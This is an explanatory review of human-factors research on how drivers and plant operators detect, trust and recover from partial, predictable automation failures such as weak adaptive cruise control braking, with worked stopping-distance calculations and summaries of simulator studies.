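# Operator Workload and Attention When Automation Fails Partially and Predictably

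## What graded and predictable automation failures are

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the car ahead by working the throttle and brakes. It can fail by switching off or by braking too weakly. Suppose traffic has stopped 100 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 km/h). To stop in time, the car must slow by at least 4.5 meters per second every second. If the cruise control switches off, the car continues at full speed. If it slows the car by only 3 meters per second every second, the driver feels something much like ordinary braking, but the car still hits the stopped traffic at about 62 km/h.

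An automation failure is graded when the system still does part of its job, as when a cruise control brakes too weakly. If it brakes too weakly on every steep descent and nowhere else, the failure is also predictable, and a driver who has learned the pattern can be ready to brake. Researchers study how such failures affect the people in charge of automated systems, who have to notice the error, decide how far to trust the system afterwards and sometimes take over from it.

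Weak braking gives the driver more time to respond than a complete switch-off, but probably less warning. If the driver can slow the car by at most 8 meters per second each second, they have about 2.7 seconds to hit the brakes and still avoid a crash when the automation brakes weakly, compared with about 1.5 seconds when it switches off. But a switch-off usually comes with a chime or a message, while the driver has to judge weak braking from the shrinking gap. Driving experiments with partial braking have tested which effect matters more.

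Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the driver's job here supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process, adjusts it and steps in when needed. Pilots do this with an autopilot, and plant operators do it with an automatic controller. For the supervisor, automation has failed whenever it does not do what the task requires, whether a part broke or the designers never built the system for that situation. The Society of Automotive Engineers, which maintains the standard levels of driving automation, counts only malfunctions as failures. The wider definition is more useful for studying operators, because a driver with too little braking has the same problem in either case.

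### Reliability, error size and predictability

Much of the literature conflates three properties of an automated system. An error is the difference between what the system did and what it should have done. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the error is zero or negligible. Error size is how large the error is on the other occasions. Predictability is how much an operator can tell about the error in advance from what they know and can see.

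When errors are graded, a reliability figure means little unless we know how large an error counts as a failure. A cruise control that always brakes 8% too weakly is 100% reliable if engineers tolerate a shortfall of 10%, and 0% reliable if they tolerate only 5%.

The four cruise controls below are invented. Each brakes correctly 90 times out of 100.

| System | Correct brakings out of 100 | Braking force missing in the other 10 | When the errors come |
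|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20% every time | only in heavy rain |
| B | 90 | 100% every time | at random |
| C | 90 | anywhere from 10% to 100% | only in heavy rain |
| D | 90 | 20% every time | at random |

Braking systems A and B are equally reliable, but over a hundred brakings A loses the equivalent of two full brakings and B loses ten. A's driver can also tell that a failure is likely when the wipers are on.

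C and D differ in whether the driver can predict when an error will occur or what form it will take. The driver of C knows when an error may come but not its form, so rain is a cue to watch closely but doesn't help the driver decide how hard to press. The driver of D never knows when an error will come but, once the braking feels weak, knows roughly how much pedal to add. D has a constant error, the same in size and direction each time, which a person can learn to correct for, whereas C has a variable error. B's failures are perfectly predictable in form because they are always complete.

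Some systems make errors that have no size in this sense. An alarm that can only sound or stay silent is either right or wrong, though the consequences of a mistake vary. By contrast, an aid that recommends a new altitude to an air traffic controller can be off by a hundred feet or by five thousand.

### Limits and malfunctions

A system-limit failure happens when automation meets a situation it can't handle, as when a lane-keeping system can't detect a lane covered by snow. A system-malfunction failure happens in normal operating conditions without any external warning, as when the same system drifts out of its lane on a clear, dry road because a sensor has failed.

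Limits can be equated with predictable failures, and malfunctions with unpredictable ones, only as a first approximation. A limit is predictable only to someone who knows about it, so a driver who has never heard that some cruise controls ignore stationary cars will be surprised when it happens. A malfunction can occur at an unforeseeable time but take a quite regular form. For example, a worn brake actuator may lose the same share of force every time.

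Limits are also more likely to come with a takeover request, an alert telling the driver to resume control, because a system can often detect problems such as fog blocking its camera. Malfunctions are more often silent failures, which the automation does not announce. The distinction is not always clear here either. A lane-keeping system that cannot read worn lane markings has arguably reached a limit, but it may steer off course without warning, and some writers on driving classify this as a malfunction.

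### Workload, attention and trust

Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited mental capacity. The best-known way to measure it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate six factors after a task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare all fifteen pairs of factors, so that the factors that mattered most in that task count most toward the total. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings.

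A workload rating given at the end covers the whole session, so it can hide a ten-second struggle with weak brakes during half an hour of easy driving. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) therefore used the NASA-TLX after each half-hour air traffic scenario and also paused the task every three minutes for a single rating from 1 to 10. Secondary-task measures don't require ratings. The experimenter gives the person a second job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and takes slow or missed responses as a sign that the main task is using up capacity. This works only if people put the main task first. Heart rate and pupil size can also indicate workload, but both respond to other things too.

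Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Complacency is monitoring automation less often than its failure rate and the consequences of a miss would justify. This benchmark is necessary because a person who seldom checks a nearly perfect system may be allocating attention sensibly. The definition also concerns behavior, which a personality questionnaire may not capture. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

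Automation bias is a related idea. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines it broadly as the tendency to rely too much on AI systems. Psychologists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean using a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence. People who do this miss problems that the machine did not flag, or follow its advice when other information in front of them contradicts it.

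Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior, and one can occur without the other, as when a pilot trusts the autopilot but has no time to engage it. Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits a system, and all three matter for graded errors.

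- **Calibration** is the match between trust and what the automation can do. A driver who believes that system A brakes correctly 99 times in 100 overtrusts it; one who believes it manages 50 distrusts it.
- **Resolution** is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. A driver who gives 8 out of 10 to a system that supplies nearly all the braking needed, and 7 to one that supplies half, has poor resolution.
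- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity may trust a car's steering and not its braking. With high temporal specificity, trust drops when the rain starts and recovers when it stops.

An operator's trust can be well calibrated on average and still leave them unprepared for predictable failures. Suppose a driver expects system A to brake correctly 90 times in 100, whatever the weather. That estimate is exactly right overall, but the driver is surprised every time the system fails in rain. The driver's trust lacks temporal specificity because it does not change with conditions. For failures that follow a pattern, temporal specificity may matter more than the overall level of trust.

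Lee and See also distinguish trust based on performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They place both reliability and predictability under performance, which illustrates the habit of merging the two. Knowing how automation works can make it predictable even without a track record. Someone who understands that the camera needs visible lane lines can foresee trouble on a snowy road before ever driving on one.

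### From "fail obviously" to a taxonomy of failure

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge looked at process plants and argued that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human leaves that human with the tasks the designer could not automate. These are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong, and people are badly placed to do either. Citing vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, especially the feel for how strongly and when to act. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while one who is out of practice may make it oscillate around the target. Operators also need time to learn what state a plant is in. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour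 early to do this, but a supervisor who has to take over after an alarm does not have that time.

One short passage of Bainbridge's paper deals directly with graded failure. Bainbridge thought catastrophic failures were relatively easy to identify, but saw a problem when automatic control "camouflages" a fault by correcting for it. For example, if a tank has a slow leak, the controller keeps the level on target by opening the inlet valve a little more each hour. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall. Engineers of the time listed "graceful degradation", or getting worse bit by bit, as an advantage of people over machines, but Bainbridge argued that machines should not copy it and that "automatic systems should fail obviously."

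That advice comes from plant experience and cognitive psychology and is not based on any experiment that varied the size of an error. It also treats gradual and hidden failures as nearly the same, but a failure can be gradual without being hidden. For example, a cruise control that kept braking at 60% and sounded a loud alarm would be failing both gracefully and obviously.

Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, counted 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* by November 2016 and judged the problems it described still unresolved. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's method to human factors itself, to look for remedies that enlarge the problem they were meant to solve.

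In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms that most later studies use. Misuse is relying on automation too much, disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for what is left to the operator. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew did not intervene as the course error built up over 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

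Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse of automation to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the dangerous condition is. An alarm might catch 99% of real faults and sound wrongly in 5% of normal cases. If one case in a thousand is a real fault, the alarm is right about 95% of the time overall, but about 98% of its soundings are false. Operators hear only the soundings, so an operator who starts ignoring the alarm is responding to how often those are false.

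The terms "misuse" and "disuse" fit partial failure less well than they fit a machine that people switch on or off. A driver who leaves cruise control engaged and adds some pressure on the accelerator is doing neither. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is "often a more graded process", but they treat it as a yes-or-no choice to keep the discussion tractable.

The latest disagreement is about what counts as an automation failure. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that nuclear plant crews in a realistic simulator did not handle faults worse when automation did more of the work, contrary to a widely held prediction. Critics replied, among other things, that the study had not tested automation failure because the fault was in a stuck relief valve, not in the automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson answered that researchers defined the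 term either too narrowly or too broadly, and used aviation accidents and incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In 2009, for example, a Turkish Airlines jet crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam after its automatic throttle, working as designed but responding to a faulty altimeter reading, cut the engines to idle as it would on touchdown.

Skraaning and Jamieson sorted failures by mechanism. Elementary failures are isolated faults in the automation's own parts or programming. Systemic failures arise from the sensors, equipment and logic that the automation depends on, as happened at Amsterdam. Human-automation interaction breakdowns come from designs that do not suit the people using them, such as hidden modes of operation. They also listed slips and misconceptions by people and organizations, separately from these three types.

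The journal printed fifteen commentaries. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, proposed four classes of their own, based on an older distinction between skilled, rule-following and knowledge-based behavior. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted failures considered within a whole system of several people and machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that the concept holds up as the boundaries of the system widen, and defended keeping several definitions. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, thought the main job of human factors was to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" and an accident still follows.

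Mumaw's objection seems the most useful for graded failures, because an interface can reveal or conceal a partial loss. The taxonomy does not rank failures by size or predictability. A cruise control with weak brakes could fall into any of the three main categories, depending on whether its actuator is worn, its radar supplies a wrong distance, or its maker never made the braking limit clear to drivers. When the taxonomy appeared, there was no evidence that operators respond differently to failures in different categories.

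### Why so many experiments used all-or-nothing failures

In a study with the usual design, Griffiths and colleagues had 204 students manage simulated air traffic with one of two aids. One aid resolved conflicts by itself, sending one aircraft of a pair up 1,000 feet. The other only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths. The three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total. The aid handled 24 and missed six, a reliability of 80%, and the screen still showed the automation as active during the misses.

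This has practical advantages for experimenters. A missed conflict is a definite event, so the participant either prevents the conflict or does not, and the researcher can time the response. The researcher can change the automation's reliability simply by changing the number of misses. Scattering the misses without a pattern keeps participants from anticipating them, which lets the researcher test how well people detect unexpected failures.

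Partial failures are harder to study than complete ones. If a cruise control's braking fades over several seconds, researchers have to decide when the failure began, and whether a driver who then brakes slightly earlier than usual noticed the fault or is just cautious. Each size of error also needs its own trials, and participants are expensive.

The drawback of the cleaner design is that it holds error size fixed and removes most of the predictability. Participants can learn how often the aid errs but very little about when. In aviation and defense work, reliability varies with the circumstances, and experienced operators learn which situations need closer checking.

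## How the size of an error affects detection and recovery

Weak braking gives drivers more time than no braking, but they take longer to notice it, so whether it is safer depends largely on which effect is larger. While the extra time follows from physics, the delay depends on people, and two simulator experiments by Swedish teams with some members in common reached opposite conclusions about whether weak braking is safer than none.

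### How much time weak braking buys

Suppose one car follows another at 30 meters per second with a gap of 60 meters, or two seconds. The car in front brakes to a stop at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). If the following car's cruise control does not brake, the gap after *t* seconds is 60 − ½ × 3.9 × *t*², and the cars touch after about 5.5 seconds. If it brakes at a steady 2.2 m/s², they touch after about 8.4 seconds, when the car in front has already stopped.

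The table gives the same calculation for other strengths of braking, as an illustration rather than experimental data. The last column assumes the driver can brake at 8 m/s².

| Braking by the cruise control | Contact if the driver does nothing | Speed difference at impact | Latest moment the driver can brake and avoid contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 s | 78 km/h | 3.9 s |
| 1.0 m/s² | 6.4 s | 67 km/h | 4.9 s |
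| 2.2 m/s² | 8.4 s | 41 km/h | 7.5 s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 9.9 s | 19 km/h | 9.5 s |
| 2.6 m/s² | no contact | – | – |

With braking of 2.2 m/s² instead of none, the driver can wait 3.6 seconds longer before pressing the pedal. Weak braking is therefore the more dangerous failure only for drivers who take at least that much longer to respond to it. The survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites an experiment in which a few seconds made a large difference: drivers detected 49% of hazards with six seconds to take over and 29% with three.

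The last two rows show that a small difference in braking can separate a harmless error from a serious one. At 2.6 m/s² the car stops by itself with more than a meter to spare, but with about 15% less braking it hits a stationary car at 41 km/h. Few drivers could probably feel the difference in the first seconds.

The shrinking gap doesn't help the driver much in noticing the fault either, because the gap also shrinks when the cruise control works. A two-second gap is 60 meters at 30 meters per second but only 30 meters at 15 meters per second. After three seconds, a cruise control that held the two-second gap exactly would have let the distance shrink to about 49 meters, while the faulty one, braking at 2.2 m/s², would still have 52. The faulty car comes closer than a working one would only after a little more than six seconds, about a second before the driver's last chance to brake. This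 example somewhat overstates how hard the fault is to notice, because it assumes that the weak braking reaches its full 2.2 m/s² immediately. A fault that weakened every command from the start would let the gap close faster early on and would be easier to notice.

### More crashes with partial loss of braking

Nilsson, Strand and colleagues (2013), in *Driver performance in the presence of adaptive cruise control related failures*, tested nearly this situation on 48 drivers. They used a moving-base simulator, which tilts and shifts the cabin so drivers feel some of the acceleration. None of the drivers regularly used adaptive cruise control, and nobody told them it would fail. They drove at up to 110 km/h on a simulated highway, with the gap to the vehicle ahead fixed at two seconds.

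Each driver experienced two of four failures. Before each one, they drove through the same scenario with the cruise control working. In both braking failures, the car in front began braking to a stop at 0.4 g when the fault started. Complete loss blocked every braking command and left the driver a little over 5 seconds before impact. Partial loss scaled the commands down and left 8 to 9 seconds. The car gave no warning in either case.

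| | Complete loss | Partial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the analysis | 22 | 21 |
| Avoided a crash by changing lane | 16 | 10 |
| Avoided a crash by slowing down | 3 | 2 |
| Collided | 3 (14%) | 9 (43%) |
| Mean impact speed (range) | 82 km/h (72–88) | 36 km/h (29–41) |

With partial loss, drivers had about three more seconds but still crashed three times as often. Nilsson and colleagues believed the initial braking misled drivers. The car began to slow, as it had in the earlier drive, so they assumed the system was working and realized too late that the braking force was too weak.

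The other two failures help test that explanation. In one, the cruise control accelerated gently toward the car in front, giving the driver 10 seconds before impact. None of the 21 drivers in the analysis collided. This failure developed even more slowly than partial loss of braking, so slowness alone can't account for the nine crashes. It may matter more that speeding up behind another car is plainly wrong, while braking too weakly is still the right kind of response. The comparison is imperfect because the car in front did not brake in the acceleration scenario.

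In the fourth failure, the cruise control ignored its speed limit and followed an accelerating car up to 150 km/h while keeping the normal gap. Eight of 22 drivers did not respond within 30 seconds. The rest took 15 seconds on average to respond after passing 110 km/h. There was little immediate danger, but the result suggests that people tolerate a good deal of error in a task they have handed over. Nilsson and colleagues suspected that this division of labor also explains why so many drivers steered around the car in front, since steering was still their job and braking would have meant taking over from the cruise control.

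de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, saw something similar at low speed. In one experiment, 24 drivers approached red lights in a car that slowed itself to 11 km/h and then switched off its automation 12 to 20 meters before the junction. Unless the driver braked, the car rolled through the light. Ten drivers did this at least once when the automation worked only around junctions, and eight when it worked throughout the drive. Yet in the same sessions every one of them avoided a pedestrian or dog that walked into the road. These drivers knew that the automation might fail at any time. A car that has already slowed for a red light looks as if it has dealt with it, though the low speed may also have made the failure seem less urgent.

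The crash counts from 2013 are weak evidence for a general rule. If error size had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time (Fisher exact test, *p* = 0.045). With one fewer crash in the partial group, that figure would be 9%. The test also assumes that the two groups contain different drivers, but about eight drivers probably experienced both braking failures. The low crash rate after complete loss may not be typical either, since Nilsson and colleagues cite an earlier simulator study in which 30% of drivers collided when the cruise control failed to slow the car at all.

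The experimenters disabled the simulator's accelerator pedal so that every driver would reach the same situation. Pressing it would hardly have helped in a braking failure, but drivers who couldn't use it may have felt less involved in controlling speed, and so may have been more inclined to steer than to brake.

Collision counts also leave out severity. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, and partial loss produced about 40% less of it per exposed driver than complete loss, despite the extra collisions. Among drivers who avoided a crash, those who experienced partial loss also kept wider safety margins. Their minimum time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) and their minimum following gap in seconds were both longer than after complete loss.

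### A second experiment found the opposite

In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and colleagues (2014) tested how 36 drivers in a moving-base simulator handled moderate, severe and complete braking failures. The automation controlled only speed for some drivers, and both speed and steering for others. Drivers handled complete failures worse than partial ones.

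Strand and colleagues recorded whether drivers passed a "point of no return", after which nothing they did could prevent a collision, rather than counting crashes (Merat and de Waard, 2014, *Human factors implications of vehicle automation*). The simulation continues instead of stopping at a virtual crash, which is more comfortable for drivers and lets researchers keep collecting data. Merat and de Waard note that the results on partial and complete failures conflict with those from 2013, and that Strand and colleagues wanted more research.

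The change of measure could explain part of the conflict, but only if the point of no return was calculated from braking alone, without steering. Anyone who passes a true point of no return will crash, so the number of drivers who pass it should equal the number who crash. A calculation based on braking alone would also count a driver who swerved at the last moment as a failure. In the worked example, a driver with no automatic braking has 1.6 seconds between the last chance to brake and the impact, compared with 0.9 seconds for one with weak braking, so this measure would make complete failures look worse. The effect could be large, because 26 of the 31 drivers who escaped the braking failures in 2013 did so by changing lane.

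The experimental results don't obviously conflict on safety margins. Time to collision was already longer in partial failures in 2013. The results conflict mainly on how many drivers got into serious trouble.

Failure size may better explain why the two studies' results differ. The 2013 experiment had a single partial failure, which was severe enough to cause a crash if the driver did nothing. Strand and colleagues tested two, one of them moderate. As the worked example shows, a cruise control that supplies nearly all the necessary braking is close to harmless even if the driver doesn't notice the fault. An average over moderate and severe failures could therefore look better than complete failure even if the severe ones were as deceptive as in 2013. The most dangerous error would be large enough to cause a crash but small enough to look like normal operation.

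Automation level affects how well drivers cope with failures. Drivers with automated steering and speed passed the point of no return in 43% of cases, against 22% for those with automated speed alone. Nilsson (2014), in *Safe Transitions to Manual Driving From Faulty Automated Driving System*, likewise concluded that drivers were more likely to control a failure when they were still steering. Automation level might also change which failure is worse. A driver who has stopped watching the road will miss the early signs of either failure, and will then do better with the one that leaves more time. Still, some of Strand's drivers had only their speed automated, like those in the 2013 study, so automation level explains the whole conflict only if the drivers with automated steering produced most of the difference.

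Practice may have played a part too. In *When Driving Automation Fails. Drivers' Experiences and Interactions*, Strand (2014) says the later experiment dealt with braking failures, whereas the earlier one mixed them with acceleration and speeding failures. If drivers in the later experiment met several braking failures each, they would have learned not to assume from the first touch of the brakes that the automation was working. Once drivers expect weak braking, it is less likely to mislead them, and they can make better use of the extra time it gives them.

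Failure size and practice seem the most likely explanations, though neither has direct support. Researchers could settle the question by varying the loss of braking in five or six steps, giving each driver only one failure, and reporting the number and speed of collisions.

### When drivers start to brake

Researchers can also use computational models of braking to examine whether partial braking could cancel out its own advantage. Most of these models start from looming, the growth of the lead car's image in the driver's eye. The image's growth rate divided by its current size is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap, or one over the time to collision.

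Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, model a driver who adds up evidence for braking until it reaches a threshold:

*dA/dt = k × ε − m + noise*

Here *A* is the evidence so far, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The term *ε* is the looming the driver sees minus the looming they predicted. The gain *k* sets how strongly *ε* counts, and *m* stands for all other evidence for or against braking.

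The model has two versions for a driver supervising adaptive cruise control, and both predict late braking. In the looming-prediction version, the driver expects the looming that a working system would produce, so only looming beyond that counts as evidence. In the lower-gain version, monitoring a machine makes the driver less alert, which lowers the gain *k*.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested them on 49 drivers in a simulator. Each driver first used ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic, and then adaptive cruise control. The car in front braked six times in each drive. At the third and sixth events of the second drive, the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning. The car in front slowed at 3.0, 3.5 or 4.0 m/s², depending on the group and the event. Since the failed system did not brake at all, the size of its error equaled this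 deceleration.

Drivers braked later when the error was smaller. They also braked later with adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control, but everyone drove with ordinary cruise control first, so the order could have affected this comparison. They reacted faster the second time the system failed to brake than the first. Afterwards, 27 of the 49 drivers said they had recognized the failure because the system did not handle the situation as they expected, and 12 mentioned the shrinking distance. Nine had noticed neither failure.

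Neither version of the model was clearly better. The lower-gain version fitted the spread of reaction times better, with *k* falling from 4.8 to 1.6, but it predicted that the delay caused by automation would shrink markedly when the car in front braked harder, and the data did not clearly show this. The looming-prediction version did almost as well without any new parameters, and it seems more consistent with the drivers' own accounts.

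These drivers experienced only complete failures, but the models can also be applied to the weak braking in the worked example. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues compare their models with a simpler one by Seppelt and Lee, in which the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after the time to collision falls to 4 seconds. Under that rule, if the cruise control does not brake at all, the driver brakes after 4.3 seconds, which is 0.4 seconds too late. If the cruise control brakes at 2.2 m/s², the driver brakes after 6.8 seconds, with 0.8 seconds to spare. A driver who responds only to looming is therefore safer with partial braking than with none.

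The looming-prediction model gives a different result. If the driver expects the system to hold a two-second gap exactly, the model with the fitted values of *k* and *m* and no noise predicts that the driver brakes after about 3.5 seconds when there is no automatic braking and after about 7 seconds when it is weak. That leaves around half a second to spare in both cases, so the expectation uses up nearly all of the extra 3.6 seconds. The exact figures depend on how the weak braking builds up, but they make Nilsson and colleagues' explanation more plausible, since even an attentive driver could be caught out by a system that appears to be working.

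The evidence that an alert reduces the delay is weaker than one might expect. In *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021), 64 drivers followed closely in a simulated convoy until the car in front either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half of the drivers received an alert. Drivers took over much sooner when the situation was urgent, for example when the car in front braked at 5 m/s² rather than 2 m/s². The alert made no statistically significant difference to takeover time, although the typical takeover was slower without it in every condition. McDonald and colleagues excluded the 11 drives that ended in crashes from the analysis, so an alert that mainly prevented crashes would have looked less useful than it was.

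### Scoring errors that come in degrees

Researchers usually record a failure as noticed or missed. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for this, classifies each trial as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection. Researchers then use the hit and false alarm rates to estimate separately how well a person can tell whether a signal is present and how readily they report one. When the failure is partial, as with weak brakes, researchers must first decide how weak the brakes have to be to count as a signal.

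Fuzzy signal detection theory, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock proposed in 2000, does not need this cut-off. It gives each event a value *s* between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs to the category of signals, and each response a value *r* on the same scale. One trial can then belong partly to several categories:

- Hit = the smaller of *s* and *r*
- Miss = *s* − *r*, or zero if that is negative
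- False alarm = *r* − *s*, or zero if that is negative
- Correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*

Suppose a cruise control falls 40% short and the driver makes up a quarter of the shortfall, so that *s* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1. The trial counts as 0.1 of a hit, 0.3 of a miss and 0.6 of a correct rejection. A conventional analysis with a cut-off at 50% would count the whole trial as a correct rejection. The hit rate for a session is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of the *s* values, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values. The usual formulas for sensitivity then apply.

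The scale for *s* is hard to choose. Setting *s* equal to the percentage of braking lost is simple but misleading, because the danger does not rise in proportion. In the worked example, the outcome changes from no crash to a 41 km/h crash over a small range of braking force. A scale based on the likely impact speed would track the danger better, but it would depend on the traffic as well as the fault. The scoring also treats a strong reaction to a moderate error as mostly a false alarm. A driver who brakes fully when *s* is 0.4 earns 0.4 of a hit and 0.6 of a false alarm, though the situation may require full braking. The scoring also leaves out timing, which often determines whether these failures lead to a crash.

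### Whether a failing system should keep working

Engineers must choose what a cruise control does when it cannot brake correctly. A fail-silent system produces output only when that output is correct, so any braking fault becomes a complete loss of braking. A fail-bounded system may keep working as long as its error stays within set limits.

The collision counts from 2013 support fail-silent design, as does Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. A driver who feels no braking has less reason to assume the system is in control.

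The lower impact speeds and the extra time favor fail-bounded design, and so does the controller's ability to compensate for some faults. A cruise control works by feedback, measuring the gap, comparing it with the target and correcting the difference. If a fault halves every braking command, the car slows too little and the gap closes, so the controller commands more braking. Half of the larger command may be enough. Shutting the system down would remove this ability to recover. But the same correction can hide the fault, as with the leaking tank.

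Nilsson and colleagues concluded that the safest arrangement would probably be to alert the driver to the failure while the car keeps braking as hard as it can. This seems right for a loss of braking force, and it removes much of the conflict between the two designs. It also suggests where to set the limit for an alarm. In the worked example, a cruise control that can still brake at 2.6 m/s² needs no help, while one that can't should sound an alarm and keep braking. That figure holds only for one speed, one gap and one rate of braking by the car in front, so a fixed percentage of lost force would be a poor limit.

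Alarms and fail-silent shutdowns also work only if the system detects that something is wrong. A cruise control with a misreading sensor may detect no fault because its calculations are consistent with the false readings. One alternative is to show drivers continuously what the system is doing so they can spot when it doesn't match the actual situation. Nilsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a display of the following gap and the time to collision improved drivers' responses when cruise control reached its limits.

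*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested head-up displays during silent failures in which the car did not detect a hazard. In a simulator, 48 drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, a line along its planned path, both or neither. A failure appeared as a pedestrian without a box, or as a planned path running through a pedestrian. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, and the planned path increased their trust most. Better awareness seemed to account for the improvement in takeovers. For a graded failure such as weak braking, the path display may be more relevant, because the car has detected the vehicle ahead and the error is in how it plans to respond. Wang and colleagues also displayed a shaded zone showing the current safety margin for braking and steering, which comes close to showing the size of the error directly.

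A system can also stay within a limit and still put the driver at risk. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated a failure in which a car began to tailgate. The car at first stayed at least 7 seconds from a collision, but partway through the drive it began to accept 3.5 seconds. If the driver did nothing, it tried to hold the shorter distance. In some drives a visual warning appeared once the margin fell below 5 seconds, and in others the only sign was the closer car ahead. Drivers' trust fell after these failures, and whether there was a warning affected their trust more than the amount of traffic did.

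The argument for keeping a faulty system running is much weaker when its error is in the wrong direction. Weak braking still slows the car and the driver only has to add to it, but a driver has to counteract a system that steers toward a hazard. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, studied this with 24 drivers in a simulator whose automation silently steered toward a motorcyclist once in every automated drive. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel, and the driver had to correct the automation continuously. In the other, the automation stopped steering entirely once the driver pushed hard enough, then gradually resumed after the driver had relaxed for more than a second.

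The more the driver's steering force conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Drivers complained about resistance to their steering, though they liked gentle guidance when it matched what they wanted. George and colleagues regard the results as preliminary because the participants were few and young and both steering modes were deliberately simple. Even so, a system that can steer the wrong way should probably yield as soon as the driver resists it, whereas a cruise control with weak brakes should keep braking when the driver steps in.

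## How trust changes after large, small, constant and erratic errors

Larger errors do not always reduce trust more than smaller ones. The amount of trust lost partly determines whether people use the automation again, such as whether a driver who once had to make up for weak brakes switches the cruise control back on. Much of the evidence comes from a simulated dairy that researchers have used since the 1980s.

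### A milk plant with faulty pumps

In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump moves it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurized. Hotter milk burns and is wasted, and cooler milk returns to the vat for another pass. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty. They set the heater by hand, but can either type in the pump's rate or leave it to an automatic controller, which matches the rate to the flow of incoming milk.

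The plant suits research on graded errors because a pump can miss its target by any amount. An experimenter can make it deliver 10% too much every time, or make its rate vary erratically around the target. The display can be wrong in the same two ways, so an operator may have an accurate pump with a faulty display. After each run, operators rate how much they trust the pump.

In two experiments on a plant of this kind, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even an error that did not affect how well the plant ran. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise worked by hand. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) review such research in *Understanding Is Key* and write that small errors can sharply reduce trust, while operators become less and less sensitive to larger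 ones. If so, a pump with a 5% error may lose much of the trust that one with a 30% error would lose.

In a 1992 experiment, John Lee and Moray gave operators two pumps and a heater, and let them control each one manually or automatically. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), operators completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. Pump faults appeared on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped steeply at the faults. *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that the faults in Lee's experiments came in four sizes, with the pump missing the operator's setting by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%.

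### Small erratic errors against large constant ones

Lee and See concluded from this research that the predictability of a fault matters as much for trust as its size. They wrote that small but unpredictable faults had affected trust more than large constant ones, citing Muir and Moray's experiments and a later paper by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh.

Lee and See thought that trust could grow despite a systematic fault, once the operator had found a way to compensate for it. For example, if a pump always delivers 10% too much, an operator who wants 20 liters per second can set it to 18.2 and get about 20. This correction doesn't work if the pump's error varies unpredictably.

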